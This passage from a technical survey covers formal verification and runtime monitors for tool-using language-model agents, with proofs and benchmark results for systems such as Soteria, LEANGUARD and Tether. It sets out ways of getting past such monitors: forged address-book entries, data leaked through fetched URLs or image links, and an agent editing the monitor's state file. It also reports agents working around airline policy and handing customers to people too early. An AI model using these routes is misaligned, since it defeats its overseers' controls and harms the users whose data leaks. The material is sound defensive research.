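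Common procedures such as cancellations can be separate sub-plans with their own contracts. Soteria verifies each sub-plan once, and a larger plan then treats the sub-plan like a tool, relying only on its contract. In tests on airline tasks, using sub-plans reduced the median plan size from 11 states to 8. The model produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 planning turns with sub-plans and in 38 of 60 without them.

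Soteria rejects any plan that contains a loop, so it would reject the workflow that returns to `approve` before each outside message, even though that workflow is safe.

### Blocking calls and returning to the plan

Soteria also needs a monitor, for two reasons. A language model still chooses each call, so the agent may depart from even a fully verified plan. And if the model runs out of attempts to write a correct plan, Soteria continues with the best partly verified one.

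The monitor adds each proposed call to the trace, with the result left blank, and evaluates the rules. This doesn't require a solver, because the arguments and earlier results are now concrete values. If the call would break a rule, the monitor blocks it and returns the reason. After a permitted call, the monitor checks the result against the tool's postcondition. If the result violates it, the monitor aborts the run, because the plan check relied on a false contract.

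In the default mode, the model sees the rest of the plan as a flowchart, which Soteria shortens as results arrive. For example, if the booking is 26 hours old, the cancellation branch disappears. After a blocked call, the model can look for another step in the flowchart. If there is none, it has to work out what to do next on its own.

The default mode lets the agent take steps outside the plan as long as they break no rule. A strict mode permits only the plan's next steps and accepts only fully verified plans. If a user asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, but the plan covers only the cancellation, the default mode allows the harmless lookup and the strict mode blocks it.

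Checking the plan also helps with some rules that a monitor can't enforce by blocking calls. One rule in the tests requires the agent to read every file back after writing it. Soteria can verify that every successful path through the plan includes this step. If the model then departs from the plan and stops early, Soteria detects the missing step only at the end of the task.

### Results on 207 tasks

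The researchers tested Soteria on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon. They compared it with four alternatives. One stated the rules only in the prompt. NeMo Guardrails added a language model that judged each call, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts checked formal rules at run time.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed without breaking a rule. The first number in each cell is for the best of the four alternatives, and the second is for Soteria.

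| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 / 60.0 | 20.2 / 35.1 | 2.3 / 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 / 62.0 | 38.6 / 45.6 | 2.3 / 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 / 70.0 | 31.6 / 56.1 | 4.7 / 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 / 88.0 | 46.5 / 90.4 | 11.6 / 18.6 |

Agents using Soteria broke no rules in any task. None of the alternatives kept more than 93% of tasks free of violations on any benchmark. However, Soteria's monitor enforces the same formulas that the researchers used to count violations, so the perfect score mainly shows that the monitor works as designed.

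Checking the plans prevented few violations by itself, presumably because the models often departed from their plans. On the airline tasks without the monitor, it raised the share of violation-free tasks from 74% to 80% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 54% to 56% for Gemini 3 Flash. Adding sub-plans made little further difference, and adding the monitor then raised both figures to 100%.

The plans seem more useful for helping agents finish their work. On retail tasks that required a change to an order or account, Opus with the rules only in its prompt made the expected type of change 57% of the time. It often gathered the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a person. With Soteria, it always made the expected type of change.

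On Toolathlon, Opus completed fewer tasks with Soteria (18.6%) than with the rules only in its prompt (30.2%), if violations are ignored. Many of the broken rules were precautions, such as reading a file back after writing it, so some users might prefer the agent that finishes more tasks.

The main results come from a single attempt at each task. The researchers also ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight. In those runs, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. Soteria cost more in conversations because the model wrote a new plan after each user message. With Opus, the cost of an airline task rose from $0.32 to $0.80. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and their cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

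A language model drafted the formal rules, and the researchers then compared them with the written policies clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 98 rules. While auditing the results, the researchers corrected some rules and added missing ones. A company using Soteria for the first time wouldn't have this chance to fix its rules before deployment.

The published rules still have gaps. The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount in both cases. In one run without guardrails, an agent upgraded a ticket to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, a workaround the policy doesn't permit. The formulas appear to allow this if the agent looks up the reservation again after the upgrade and confirms that the passenger hasn't flown.

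### What a checker can always decide

A plan without loops has a finite number of paths, so a checker can go through all of them. If the plan has loops, the search may produce new symbolic states forever. Whether an algorithm can always determine if such a plan obeys the policy depends on what the plan and the policy do with their data.

Checking is easiest when the registers have only finitely many possible values, because a plain automaton can then replace the guarded one, as the six-state automaton does for three outside addresses. With that automaton, the five-step email workflow has 30 pairs, and the plan's own variables can multiply this number. Guards alone don't cause a problem because, as D'Antoni and colleagues point out, an automaton without registers has finitely many configurations even if its guards apply to infinitely many possible inputs.

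With unlimited addresses, the question remains decidable if the plan and the policy only test whether addresses are equal. If neither mentions a particular address, swapping the caterer's address with the florist's throughout a trace can't change whether the trace is permitted. The checker therefore only needs to cover each possible pattern of equal and different addresses. There are two patterns for two addresses and five for three.

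An algorithm can always determine whether an automaton that reads a trace once from left to right accepts at least one trace, a result Demri and Lazić review in *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata*. If Error is the accepting state, the algorithm determines whether any trace can reach it. According to *Safety alternating automata on data words* (2008), the problem is NP-complete or PSPACE-complete, depending on details of the definition. The known algorithms therefore take exponential time in the worst case, but this matters little for an automaton as small as the one for email.

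D'Antoni and colleagues show that a policy can also include conditions on single values, such as "this is an outside address", provided an algorithm can decide those conditions. For each register, their method keeps a formula describing the values it may contain, and it uses these formulas to find transitions that no run can take. One such transition is in their earlier example, where a stored multiple of 3 can't satisfy the next condition.

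Counters can make the problem undecidable. Demri and Lazić cite Marvin Minsky's 1967 result that an automaton can imitate any computer program if it has two unlimited counters that it can raise by one, lower by one and compare with zero. A checker that worked for all such automata could therefore decide whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

A policy might need such counters if an agent orders and returns goods at two warehouses and its permissions depend on whether each warehouse has outstanding orders. A checker may still succeed on this policy, because the theorem rules out only a method that works for every case. Many counting rules also have a fixed limit, which puts them in the finite case. For example, a cap of five outside messages per session needs only the counts from zero to five.

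*Register automata with linear arithmetic* describes automata that can calculate with rational numbers, and several questions about them remain decidable. The paper leaves open whether an algorithm can decide if a restricted version of these automata reaches a given configuration.

### Bounds, invariants and over-approximation

A checker can handle loops by checking only runs up to a fixed number of calls. This can find violations, but it can't rule out a violation in a longer run. The search that Doshi and colleagues used for their calendar agent had this limitation. However, if the harness stops every run after 100 calls, a check of all runs up to that length is complete.

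Such a check may be too slow. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that model checking becomes intractable as plans get longer and their vocabulary grows. Ten tools allow 100 million different sequences of eight calls. The plain product search avoids most of this work by merging paths that reach the same pair, but symbolic states often differ and are harder to merge.

An invariant can cover a loop of any length. It is a statement that is true every time the plan returns to the same point. Suppose an agent writes to everyone on a list, and `approve(a)` finishes only if a person agrees:

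```
read_mail()
for a in recipients:
    approve(a)
    send_external(a)
```

A suitable invariant is that the automaton is in Sensitive at the start of each pass. This is true before the first pass because the agent has just read mail. During a pass, the approval moves the automaton to Approved and sets $x = a$. The message then satisfies the guard, and the automaton returns to Sensitive before the next pass. The plan is therefore safe for a list of any length. It can be difficult to find an invariant that is strong enough. For example, "the automaton is in some live state" would be too weak here.

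Hamlen, Jones and Sridhar (2011) used invariants to check security automata in Java programs. One tool inserts a monitor into the program's code, and a separate checker, Cheko, verifies the combined program before it runs, so users don't have to trust the tool that inserted the monitor.

One of their policies allows a program to send at most ten emails. The inserted code keeps a count $S$ and stops the program if it tries to send another email when $S = 10$. Cheko tracks this count separately from the policy automaton's state $A$, because the two can briefly differ while the inserted code updates $S$. Let $S'$ be the count before the update. A violation would require

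$$A = S'\ \wedge\ S' \neq 10\ \wedge\ A = 10,$$

which has no solution. The middle condition comes from the inserted test, so Cheko would reject the program if the test were missing.

Cheko uses the invariant $A = S$ for every loop. It rejects any program that doesn't maintain this invariant, even a safe one. In tests on 24 Java programs, verification took between 35 seconds and three hours, although the search of the security-relevant code never took more than 196 seconds. One program failed at first because its general error handler could interrupt the inserted code and leave $S$ different from $A$. The researchers traced this to a flaw in the tool that inserts the monitors.

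The same method is harder to apply to an agent because no readable code determines which call the language model will choose. A checker has to treat the model's choice as an unknown value, like the recipient `r` in the reply plan.

When the data are too complicated, the checker can over-approximate the plan, for example by ignoring a counter and following both branches of every test on it. If no run of the simplified plan reaches Error, the original plan is safe.

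Demri and Lazić study a less drastic simplification, in which counters may increase by mistake at any time. Every correct run is still possible, and an algorithm can always decide whether an automaton with these counters reaches a given state. But the worst-case running time grows so fast that the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

A false condition is more dangerous than a missing one, which can cause only false alarms. If a tool's contract wrongly guarantees that the flown-status check returns true, Soteria can accept a plan that ignores the result. The choice of what to leave out also matters. For the email rule, a checker can usually ignore how many outstanding orders a warehouse has, but if it ignores the test `r == p` in the reply plan, it again reports a path to Error.

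## Proving that no executed sequence reaches the error state

The examples so far suggest that a monitor keeps an agent out of the error state and that a product search misses no violation. Short proofs establish both claims for guarded automata with any number of states. Each proof relies on assumptions about the guards, the data and the tools, and when an assumption fails, an attacker can often get around the policy.

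### Notation

As before, a configuration $c = (q, v)$ is the automaton's state together with its register values. It is live if $q$ is live. For an event $e$, let $\text{next}(c, e)$ be the configuration that the automaton moves to. We assume that exactly one guard holds for each configuration and event, so $\text{next}(c, e)$ is always defined and unique.

For a whole trace, write $\varepsilon$ for the empty trace and $e\tau$ for the event $e$ followed by the trace $\tau$. The configuration after a trace is then

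$$\text{run}(c, \varepsilon) = c, \qquad \text{run}(c, e\tau) = \text{run}(\text{next}(c, e), \tau).$$

A trace $\tau$ is compliant from $c$ if $\text{run}(c, \tau)$ is live. Since the automaton never leaves an error state, a compliant trace also leaves it live after every earlier event.

The monitor receives a sequence $\pi$ of proposed calls, one at a time (a later section deals with parallel calls). It computes the next configuration before each call. If that configuration is live, the monitor stores it and lets the call run. Otherwise, it blocks the call and keeps the old configuration. The calls that actually run are

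$$\text{out}(c, \varepsilon) = \varepsilon, \qquad \text{out}(c, e\pi) = \begin{cases} e\ \text{out}(\text{next}(c, e), \pi) & \text{if } \text{next}(c, e) \text{ is live},\\ \text{out}(c, \pi) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For example, if the email agent starts in Clean and proposes `read_mail`, `send_external`, `send_internal`, the monitor blocks the second call, so the executed trace is `read_mail`, `send_internal`.

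### Run-time soundness

*Theorem 1.* For every live configuration $c$ and every finite sequence $\pi$ of proposed calls, $\text{run}(c, \text{out}(c, \pi))$ is live.

The proof is by induction on the number of proposed calls. If the agent proposes no calls, nothing runs, and the automaton stays in $c$, which is live. Assume the theorem holds for sequences of $n$ calls from every live configuration, and take a sequence $e\pi$ of $n + 1$ calls.

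Suppose first that $c' = \text{next}(c, e)$ is live. The monitor lets $e$ run, so

$$\text{run}(c, \text{out}(c, e\pi)) = \text{run}(c, e\ \text{out}(c', \pi)) = \text{run}(c', \text{out}(c', \pi)).$$

The last configuration is live by the assumption for $n$ calls, applied to $c'$. If $\text{next}(c, e)$ is instead an error configuration, the monitor blocks $e$ and keeps $c$. Then $\text{out}(c, e\pi) = \text{out}(c, \pi)$, and the same assumption, applied to $c$, completes the proof.

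The theorem covers every live configuration, although a session normally starts in only one, because an induction that covered only Clean would fail after the first call. For example, if the proposals are `read_mail`, `send_external`, the first call moves the automaton to Sensitive, where `send_external` leads to Error. The induction hypothesis would cover the remaining `send_external` only from Clean, where it is harmless.

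For the same reason, the induction assumption has to cover every register value as well as every live state. The automaton is in Approved after either `approve(caterer)` or `approve(florist)`, but a message to the florist is compliant only after `approve(florist)`.

A proof can also split off the last call instead of the first, as *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) does. Its proof assumes that the state after $k$ steps satisfies the security rules and shows that the next state does too. The starting state can then stay fixed, but the argument for the next step must still hold for any state the first $k$ steps could have produced.

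Both versions concern the state after a call. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) explains why in a remark on its induction proof: checking the old state together with the proposed action would support only a weaker claim. Suppose an agent may transfer at most 500 per day, has already transferred 400 and proposes another 200. The old total and the new transfer are each within the limit, but the new total would be 600.

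Theorem 1 assumes nothing about the language model. An agent may change its plans after a refusal, obey an injected instruction or try every call on its list, but it still proposes a finite sequence of calls in each run, and the theorem covers every such sequence. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) has a similar soundness theorem, which assumes only that the monitor intercepts the agent's actions and turns them into the right events. The next section examines systems with machine-checked guarantees, including *LEANGUARD*.

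The proof depends on the monitor keeping the old configuration after it blocks a call. Suppose an agent may delete a folder only after backing it up, and a separate storage rule refuses the backup. If the automaton for the backup rule has already moved to "backed up", the monitor will let the agent delete the only copy. The stored configuration is then no longer $\text{run}(c, \tau)$ for the executed trace $\tau$. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) avoids this by definition, since a blocked proposal causes no transition and leaves the stored state unchanged.

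### Transparency

*Theorem 2.* If a trace $\tau$ is compliant from a live configuration $c$, then $\text{out}(c, \tau) = \tau$.

The proof is again by induction. The empty trace passes unchanged. For a compliant trace $e\tau$, the configuration $\text{next}(c, e)$ must be live, because the automaton would otherwise still be in an error state at the end. The monitor therefore lets $e$ run. The rest of the trace is compliant from $\text{next}(c, e)$, so it passes unchanged by the induction hypothesis.

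Because $c$ can be any live configuration, the theorem also applies after a refusal. If the monitor blocks an unapproved message and the agent continues with compliant calls, all of those calls run.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) expresses soundness and transparency as set inclusions. Let $P$ be the set of traces that the policy permits and $L$ the set that the monitor lets through. Soundness means $L \subseteq P$ and transparency means $P \subseteq L$, so a monitor with both properties lets through exactly the traces that the policy permits ($L = P$).

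Theorem 2 requires exact guards, meaning that the monitor's code must give the same results as the policy's guards. Suppose a person approves `orders@caterer.example` and the agent writes to `Orders@caterer.example`. If the policy treats these as the same address but the code's comparison is case-sensitive, the monitor blocks a compliant message. The monitor is still sound, because no forbidden message gets through. A repair that compared only the part after the @ sign would make it unsound, because the agent could then write to anyone at the caterer's company.

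The code also has to finish. Basin and colleagues require a check that always halts with an answer. If a guard sends a hard query to a solver that never returns, the agent's call never runs. That is safe, but the monitor has in effect blocked a call that may have been compliant.

### Static soundness

For the check before a run, the proof has to connect two descriptions of the same agent. A real configuration $k$ contains everything that can affect a run: the workflow step, the program's data, the automaton's state and the registers. A pair $p$ in the product contains only the workflow step and the automaton's state, and sometimes a formula about the data. We say $k$ matches $p$ if they have the same workflow step and automaton state, and the values in $k$ satisfy the formula if there is one.

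The product is an over-approximation if it meets these conditions:

1. The real starting configuration matches the product's first pair.
2. If $k$ matches $p$ and the agent can move from $k$ to $k'$, then the product has an edge from $p$ to some pair $p'$ that matches $k'$. If the move involves no event and no new workflow step, $k'$ may match $p$ itself.

*Theorem 3.* If the search finds no reachable error pair in such a product, no real run reaches an error state.

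Let $k_0 \rightarrow k_1 \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow k_n$ be any real run. $k_0$ matches the first pair $p_0$ by the first condition. Each move of the agent has a counterpart in the product by the second condition, so the search can reach pairs $p_1, \dots, p_n$ that match $k_1, \dots, k_n$. Matching configurations have the same automaton state, and the search found no pair in an error state, so $k_n$ is not in an error state.

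In the five-step email workflow, for instance, a run that reads twelve messages and writes to a caterer matches the same five pairs as a run that reads forty and writes to a florist, so the search covers both without using the contents of the inbox.

Theorists call this kind of matching a simulation. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* uses it to compare a language-model agent with a reference agent that differs only in making no injected requests. The reference agent doesn't have to match the language-model agent's internal steps, or its injected requests, since the monitor will deny those. The matching ignores timing, so the result can't rule out an agent that leaks information through the length of its pauses.

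Agentproof's lemma is a special case of Theorem 3, with no registers or data. Xavier and colleagues define an extraction as correct if the graph has exactly the steps and transitions of the real workflow. Theorem 3 requires only that the graph include all of them.

A false tool contract breaks the second condition, because the real configuration after the call no longer matches the formula. *ToolGate* (2026), which sketches an induction proof for sequences of tool calls, therefore assumes that every tool contract is sound. *Soteria* makes the same assumption for tools, but uses code to test the language model's answers at run time. For example, a plan that asks the model to choose flights can require that every flight have enough seats. The checker relies on this condition, and the run stops if the model's answer still fails it after a limited number of retries, so no run continues from an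 answer that violates the condition.

A reachable error pair doesn't imply that a real run can violate the policy, so the converse of Theorem 3 is false. The earlier workflow that tests the same address twice is a counterexample, since every edge on the reported path occurs in some real run but no single run contains them all. The proof doesn't work in reverse because a path in the product may join moves that start from different real configurations.

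Theorems 2 and 3 together guarantee that if a workflow passes the check and a monitored agent follows it, every trace is compliant, so the monitor never blocks a call. For example, the policy won't stop such an agent after it has cancelled a traveller's flight but before it has booked the replacement.

### Gaps and overlaps

If the guards leave a gap, $\text{next}(c, e)$ has no value. For example, a policy might combine the email rule with the earlier payment limit, which has a gap at exactly 100. A workflow pays exactly 100, reads mail and then writes to an outside address without approval. A search that tracks data finds no transition for the payment, so it stops and reports no path to Error. The real agent makes the payment and continues. If the automaton ignores events without a transition, it stays in Clean after the payment, then moves to Sensitive and then to Error. This breaks the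 second condition of Theorem 3, because the real payment has no counterpart in the product.

A monitor would still catch the unapproved message in this example, but it would have no basis for deciding whether to allow the payment. If it allows the payment, it may break a rule the author meant to write. If it refuses, Theorem 1 still holds, but the author may have wanted to permit payments of exactly 100.

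Overlapping guards give $\text{next}(c, e)$ several values. Suppose we change the guards to $a \leq 100$, which leads back to Clean, and $a \geq 100$, which leads to Error. A payment of 100 from Clean can then lead to either state. Schneider's automaton rejects an event only when it leaves no possible state other than Error, so it permits the payment because Clean is still possible. A stricter monitor blocks the payment because it rejects any event that could lead to Error.

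The right reading depends on the reason for the overlap. Sapien's overlaps represent different guesses about which part of the user's request a call belongs to, and one good guess is enough. In the payment rule, one of the author's own guards forbids the payment, so the stricter reading seems safer.

Problems also arise if the checker and the monitor use different readings. The product search in the earlier sections reports any reachable error pair, so it uses the strict reading. With a more lenient monitor, the search can only raise extra alarms. But if the checker is lenient and the monitor strict, a workflow can pass the check and the monitor can still stop it halfway, which the guarantee for the traveller was supposed to prevent.

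The theorems can still cover overlaps if we treat the set of possible configurations as a single configuration of a larger automaton. Under the lenient reading, the monitor drops error configurations from the set, and the empty set counts as the error. Under the strict reading, any set that contains an error configuration counts as an error. Each event then leads to exactly one next set, as long as the strict version has no gaps. The new automaton may have far more configurations than the old one, but the proofs don't depend on the number of configurations.

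### Forged values and missed effects

Theorem 1 applies to the values the monitor receives, which may be false. Suppose the monitor checks whether a recipient is a colleague in the company's address book, which automatically adds contacts from the signatures of incoming messages. An attacker sends a message whose signature names the company's finance department. When an injected instruction makes the agent write to the attacker, the monitor records `send_internal`, and the automaton stays in Sensitive. The recorded trace is compliant, as the theorem guarantees, but the mail has left the company.

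The guards should therefore use only values that an attacker can't write, such as the domain in the address itself. *LEANGUARD* grounds every proposed call in trusted evidence before it evaluates the policy.

Schneider requires that the monitored program can't write to the variables that hold the automaton's state. Registers need the same protection. This protection is easy to get wrong with a coding agent. If the monitor keeps its state in a file and the agent has a command line on the same machine, the agent may be able to edit the file and change the state from Sensitive to Approved.

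The mapping from tool calls to events can also miss an effect. Fetching a web page both reads data and sends the page's address to a server. After reading the inbox, an agent could put a summary of the mail in the address of a page it fetches from an attacker's site. If the monitor records the fetch only as a read, the automaton doesn't enter the error state, even though the attacker has received the summary.

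In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, a single tool call, such as fetching a web address, can produce several events, which the monitor handles one after another. For the email rule, a fetch should produce the event `send_external` unless the site belongs to the company. The monitor should process all of a call's events before the call runs. Because the automaton never leaves an error state, the monitor only needs to check the configuration after the last event.

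A more general test of a mapping is whether two calls with the same event and configuration should always get the same verdict. If a company forbids outside attachments but the event `send_external` doesn't record whether a message has one, no automaton reading these events can enforce the rule exactly. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* explicitly requires the state to include anything relevant that the description of an action omits.

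### Results that the monitor can't prevent

The proofs so far have assumed that the monitor can block every event, but it cannot block the result of a tool call. The monitor can stop the agent from calling a payment service, but once the service has returned "declined", the monitor can only record that result. A person's approval also reaches the monitor from outside.

Basin and colleagues distinguish controllable events, which a monitor can prevent, from "only observable" events, which it can't. In one of their examples, nobody may log in for three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent failures or stop the clock, but it can refuse logins, so the policy is enforceable. In another, the system must deliver within three time units of a request. That policy is unenforceable for the same reason as Schneider's limit on waiting times.

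To include observable events in Theorem 1, one more condition is necessary:

$$\text{if } c \text{ is live and } o \text{ is only observable, then } \text{next}(c, o) \text{ is live.}$$

The definition of $\text{out}$ also changes, because an observable event always becomes part of the executed trace. The induction then has a third case, in which the next event is $o$. This event happens whatever the monitor does. The new configuration $\text{next}(c, o)$ is live by the condition, so the induction hypothesis covers the remaining events. Without the condition, the theorem can fail after a single event.

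The condition is easy to check in a transition table, where no live row may contain Error in the columns for observable events. The email automaton meets it because `approve` leads from each live state to another live state. The condition can be stricter than necessary because it also covers configurations that no run can reach.

Consider a rule that an agent may not have a confidential message in its context while it is chatting with an outsider. The agent opens a chat and calls `read_mail`, and one of the messages turns out to be confidential. If this result leads to Error, the monitor can detect the violation but not prevent it. The author has several options:

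- The monitor refuses `read_mail` while a chat is open. This enforces the rule but also blocks harmless reading, so the monitor is no longer transparent for the original policy.
- The result leads to a new live state in which the agent can't post to the chat. This is the pattern of the login example, and it permits more work, but it replaces the original rule with a rule about posting.
- The harness holds the result back until the monitor has inspected it. The tool's result is still only observable, but its delivery to the model is now a separate event that the monitor can block.

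Holding back the result works for tools that only read data, but not for tools that change something. If a payment goes to the wrong account, hiding the confirmation from the model doesn't reverse the payment.

After a call, *Soteria*'s monitor re-evaluates the rules that depend on the call's result. If a rule fails only at this second check, the call has already taken effect.

Basin and colleagues prove exactly which policies a monitor can enforce, given a set of possible traces whose finite members an algorithm can recognise. The policy must meet three conditions. It must permit the empty trace, an algorithm must be able to decide whether a finite trace can still be part of a permitted one, and every violation must be certain at some event that the monitor can block. The last condition replaces the ordinary definition of a safety property. The delivery rule is a safety property in the ordinary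 sense, but it fails this condition because its violation becomes certain only at the clock tick, which the monitor cannot block.

The distinction also limits what a theorem can guarantee about the world outside the agent. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* concludes that every reachable state satisfies the security rules, but in its model only the agent's actions change the state. If the rule is that a shop's stock never falls below ten items, an employee can break it by selling an item at the counter when ten are left. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) models such outside events as steps that the system doesn't control. Its policy governs only which actions the system authorises and doesn't guarantee that the world stays in a permitted state.

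### The policy, the task and actions outside the trace

The theorems cannot show that the policy is the right one. All three hold for an automaton with a single live state and no transition to Error, because it permits everything. Schneider recommends that policy writers derive consequences from a formal policy, run it on scenarios or build a prototype, and compare the results with what they intended.

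Even with a proof about a particular rule, the automaton may not enforce what the rule appears to mean. Xavier and colleagues prove soundness for three of Agentproof's rule forms, including `a -> F b`, by induction on the trace. The proof does not correct the weakness of their deployment rule, which a single unapproved deployment still satisfies.

The theorems also don't show that the agent finishes its task. *Soteria* defines conformance as a condition on the trace and utility as a condition on the final state of the environment, for example that the reservation is cancelled. An agent that does nothing conforms to every rule about what must come before a cancellation. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* always permits one action, which hands control to a person and ends the run safely, but the person may still have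 to do the work.

Finally, the theorems can't prove that the monitor receives every action, because an action that bypasses it isn't part of the trace. Complete mediation is therefore an assumption in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, and engineers have to establish it separately for each agent. Some actions don't look like tool calls. If a chat window automatically loads images from web addresses in the agent's replies, the agent can leak the inbox by putting its text in an image address in an ordinary reply. The agent has called no tool since `read_mail`, so the automaton is still in Sensitive.

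## What the machine-checked proofs of agent monitors cover

The three theorems above have short proofs because they describe an idealized monitor. A real monitor also has a policy language, error handling and rules that interact, and a proof that covers these quickly becomes too long to check reliably by eye. Several groups therefore use software to check their proofs.

### What Lean and Dafny check

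In Lean, a user defines functions, states a theorem about them and supplies a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks every step of the proof against fixed logical rules. The theorem on run-time soundness could be stated like this:

```
theorem monitor_sound (c : Config) (calls : List Event) :
    Live c → Live (run c (out c calls))
```

Lean's kernel rejects a wrong step whether a person or a language model wrote it, but it can't check whether the definitions are the right ones. If someone defined `Live` so that it also holds in the error state, Lean would still accept the theorem, but the theorem would be worthless. Anyone who relies on a Lean proof therefore has to read the statement and the definitions, though not the proof itself. They should also check for `sorry`, a placeholder for an unfinished proof, and for extra axioms, which Lean accepts without proof.

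In Dafny, which Soteria uses to check plans, a programmer annotates each method with conditions that must hold before and after it runs. Dafny turns the code and annotations into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver. Using Dafny usually takes less work than writing a Lean proof, but it requires trusting the translation and the solver, which are much larger than Lean's kernel.

In both cases the proof covers source code. Running the code also requires a compiler, an operating system and usually some ordinary code that connects the verified part to the agent. None of the systems below comes with a proof that covers all these parts.

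### One proof for every policy

*LEANGUARD* uses compiled Lean code to allow or block each tool call. Its policies consist of permit, requirement and forbid rules. A call must match at least one permit, meet every requirement that applies to it and match no forbid. The monitor also fails closed, meaning it blocks a call when it can't evaluate a rule it needs. This matters for rules with a negation. If the recipient were missing and the monitor treated "the recipient is on the blocklist" as false, then "the recipient is not on the blocklist" would be true and the call would pass.

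The policy author doesn't name any states. Rules look back over the recorded events instead, using three operators. PREVIOUS refers to the preceding event, ONCE requires that something happened earlier, and SINCE requires that a condition has held ever since some earlier event. These are enough for the guarded email rule. An outside message to $r$ is permitted if the events before it satisfy

$$\neg\,\text{ONCE}(\text{read\_mail})\ \vee\ \text{SINCE}\big(\neg(\text{read\_mail} \vee \text{approve} \vee \text{send\_external}),\ \text{approve}(r)\big).$$

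The first part holds in Clean. The second part requires an approval of $r$ with no later reading, approval or outside message, which corresponds to Approved with $x = r$. An author can also limit an operator to events about a single resource or to a time window, so that, for example, an approval expires after ten minutes.

The main theorem relates the code that evaluates such rules to a separate definition of the operators. That definition uses LeanLTL, an existing Lean library for temporal logic whose operators normally look forward in time. The researchers therefore reverse the history, so that the newest event comes first and "once" becomes "eventually". They prove that for every formula and history, the evaluator returns true exactly when the reversed history satisfies the formula. They then extend the result to the monitor's whole decision, proving that every call it allows satisfies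 the policy under the separate definition.

Because the theorem covers every policy, a company that changes its rules doesn't need a new proof of the engine. Lean checks the proofs when someone builds the policy, so the checking adds no delay to individual calls. A script also rejects any exported theorem that depends on `sorry` or a nonstandard axiom.

Like the earlier theorems, this one doesn't show that the policy is written correctly. If the policy's author leaves `approve` out of the parentheses in the formula above, an approval of the caterer stays valid after the person approves the florist instead, and the monitor enforces that wrong rule exactly. For one policy template, the researchers also proved that the policy itself admits only calls that use a tool with a reviewed description, have a valid grant for each of their effects and, if they need approval, come with an unused confirmation.

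The guarantee depends on an adapter that reads the company's database and reports facts such as who owns an order. The theorem assumes that these reports are correct and that every consequential call passes through the monitor. It does not cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent. In some of the tests, a language model simulated the customer's confirmation screen. An audit later found incorrect consent records, including one that omitted the customer's payment limit.

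### What LEANGUARD's tests measure

The researchers tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks from τ²-bench. Without the monitor, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids. With it, they executed none, but this follows from the design, because the monitor enforces the same rules that define a violation.

The effect on task success is more informative. Success fell from 72.7% without the guard to 68.9% when the agent was told only that its call had not run. When the agent also received the violated rule and a hint, success was 70.9%, which is not significantly below 72.7%.

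A language model that judged the transcripts against the original written policy still flagged 6.5% of the episodes with hints, compared with 9.7% without a monitor. The researchers audited the 88 flagged episodes. In some, the judge had ignored facts available to the monitor. In others, the agent had broken a rule that nobody had formalized, such as the rule against transferring a customer to a person too early.

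The second benchmark, DTap, contains prompt injection attacks. Direct attacks, in which the malicious instruction is in the request itself, succeeded 57.9% of the time without the monitor and 5.9% with it. But success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The researchers had given the agents permission to read but not to write, so the agents couldn't book a trip or place a trade. About half of the lost tasks were medical cases in which the monitor refused to register the patient. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely need writes, success stayed at about 75% while direct attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. This suggests that the monitor can be useful without blocking many ordinary tasks, but that the overall drop in attack success is mostly due to how little the agents were allowed to do.

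In each of the 289 attacks that still succeeded, the monitor had allowed no tool call that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's reply, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. *LEANGUARD* checks only tool calls, so its theorem doesn't cover replies.

Lean can also search for a permitted version of a refused call. If an account has spent 60 of a budget of 100 and the agent proposes to spend another 70, Lean might prove that spending 40 is allowed. In a test on 252 recorded refusals caused by wrong argument values, Lean found an alternative and proved it was permitted in 88 cases, taking a median of 2 milliseconds. Most of the alternatives changed the payment method. The search ran after the episodes had ended, so its effect on live agents is unknown. Someone also has to define which changes preserve the user's intention, since a permitted call may still not be what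 the user wanted.

### Proofs about the effects of shell commands

*LEANGUARD* blocked 2,728 general shell commands in the DTap tests because it could not predict their effects. A single command can run a script that reads dozens of files and contacts a server. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) address this by running the command first and then deciding whether to keep its effects.

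The command runs in a disposable layer over the file system. A tracer records the command's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, and a proxy holds back its network traffic. Tether uses these records to infer abstract actions such as read, copy and upload. It checks each network request before forwarding it, and it keeps the file changes only if the policy permits every action.

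Suppose an agent uploads a status report to GitHub, copies a confidential inventory over the report and then runs the same upload command again. Tether permits the first upload and refuses the second, because the copy gave the report the inventory's label. Tether would still refuse the second upload if the agent had passed the inventory through several temporary files.

Tether's state has three parts: a label for everything the agent has read, the agent's privilege level, and labels for files and network addresses. The labels are ordered by strictness, for example Public, Internal, Sensitive, Secret. Data combined from two sources gets a label at least as strict as both. Eleven abstract actions change this state in fixed ways. Policy authors choose the labels and write guards that compare them or test whether a file or address is on a list, but they don't define states of their own.

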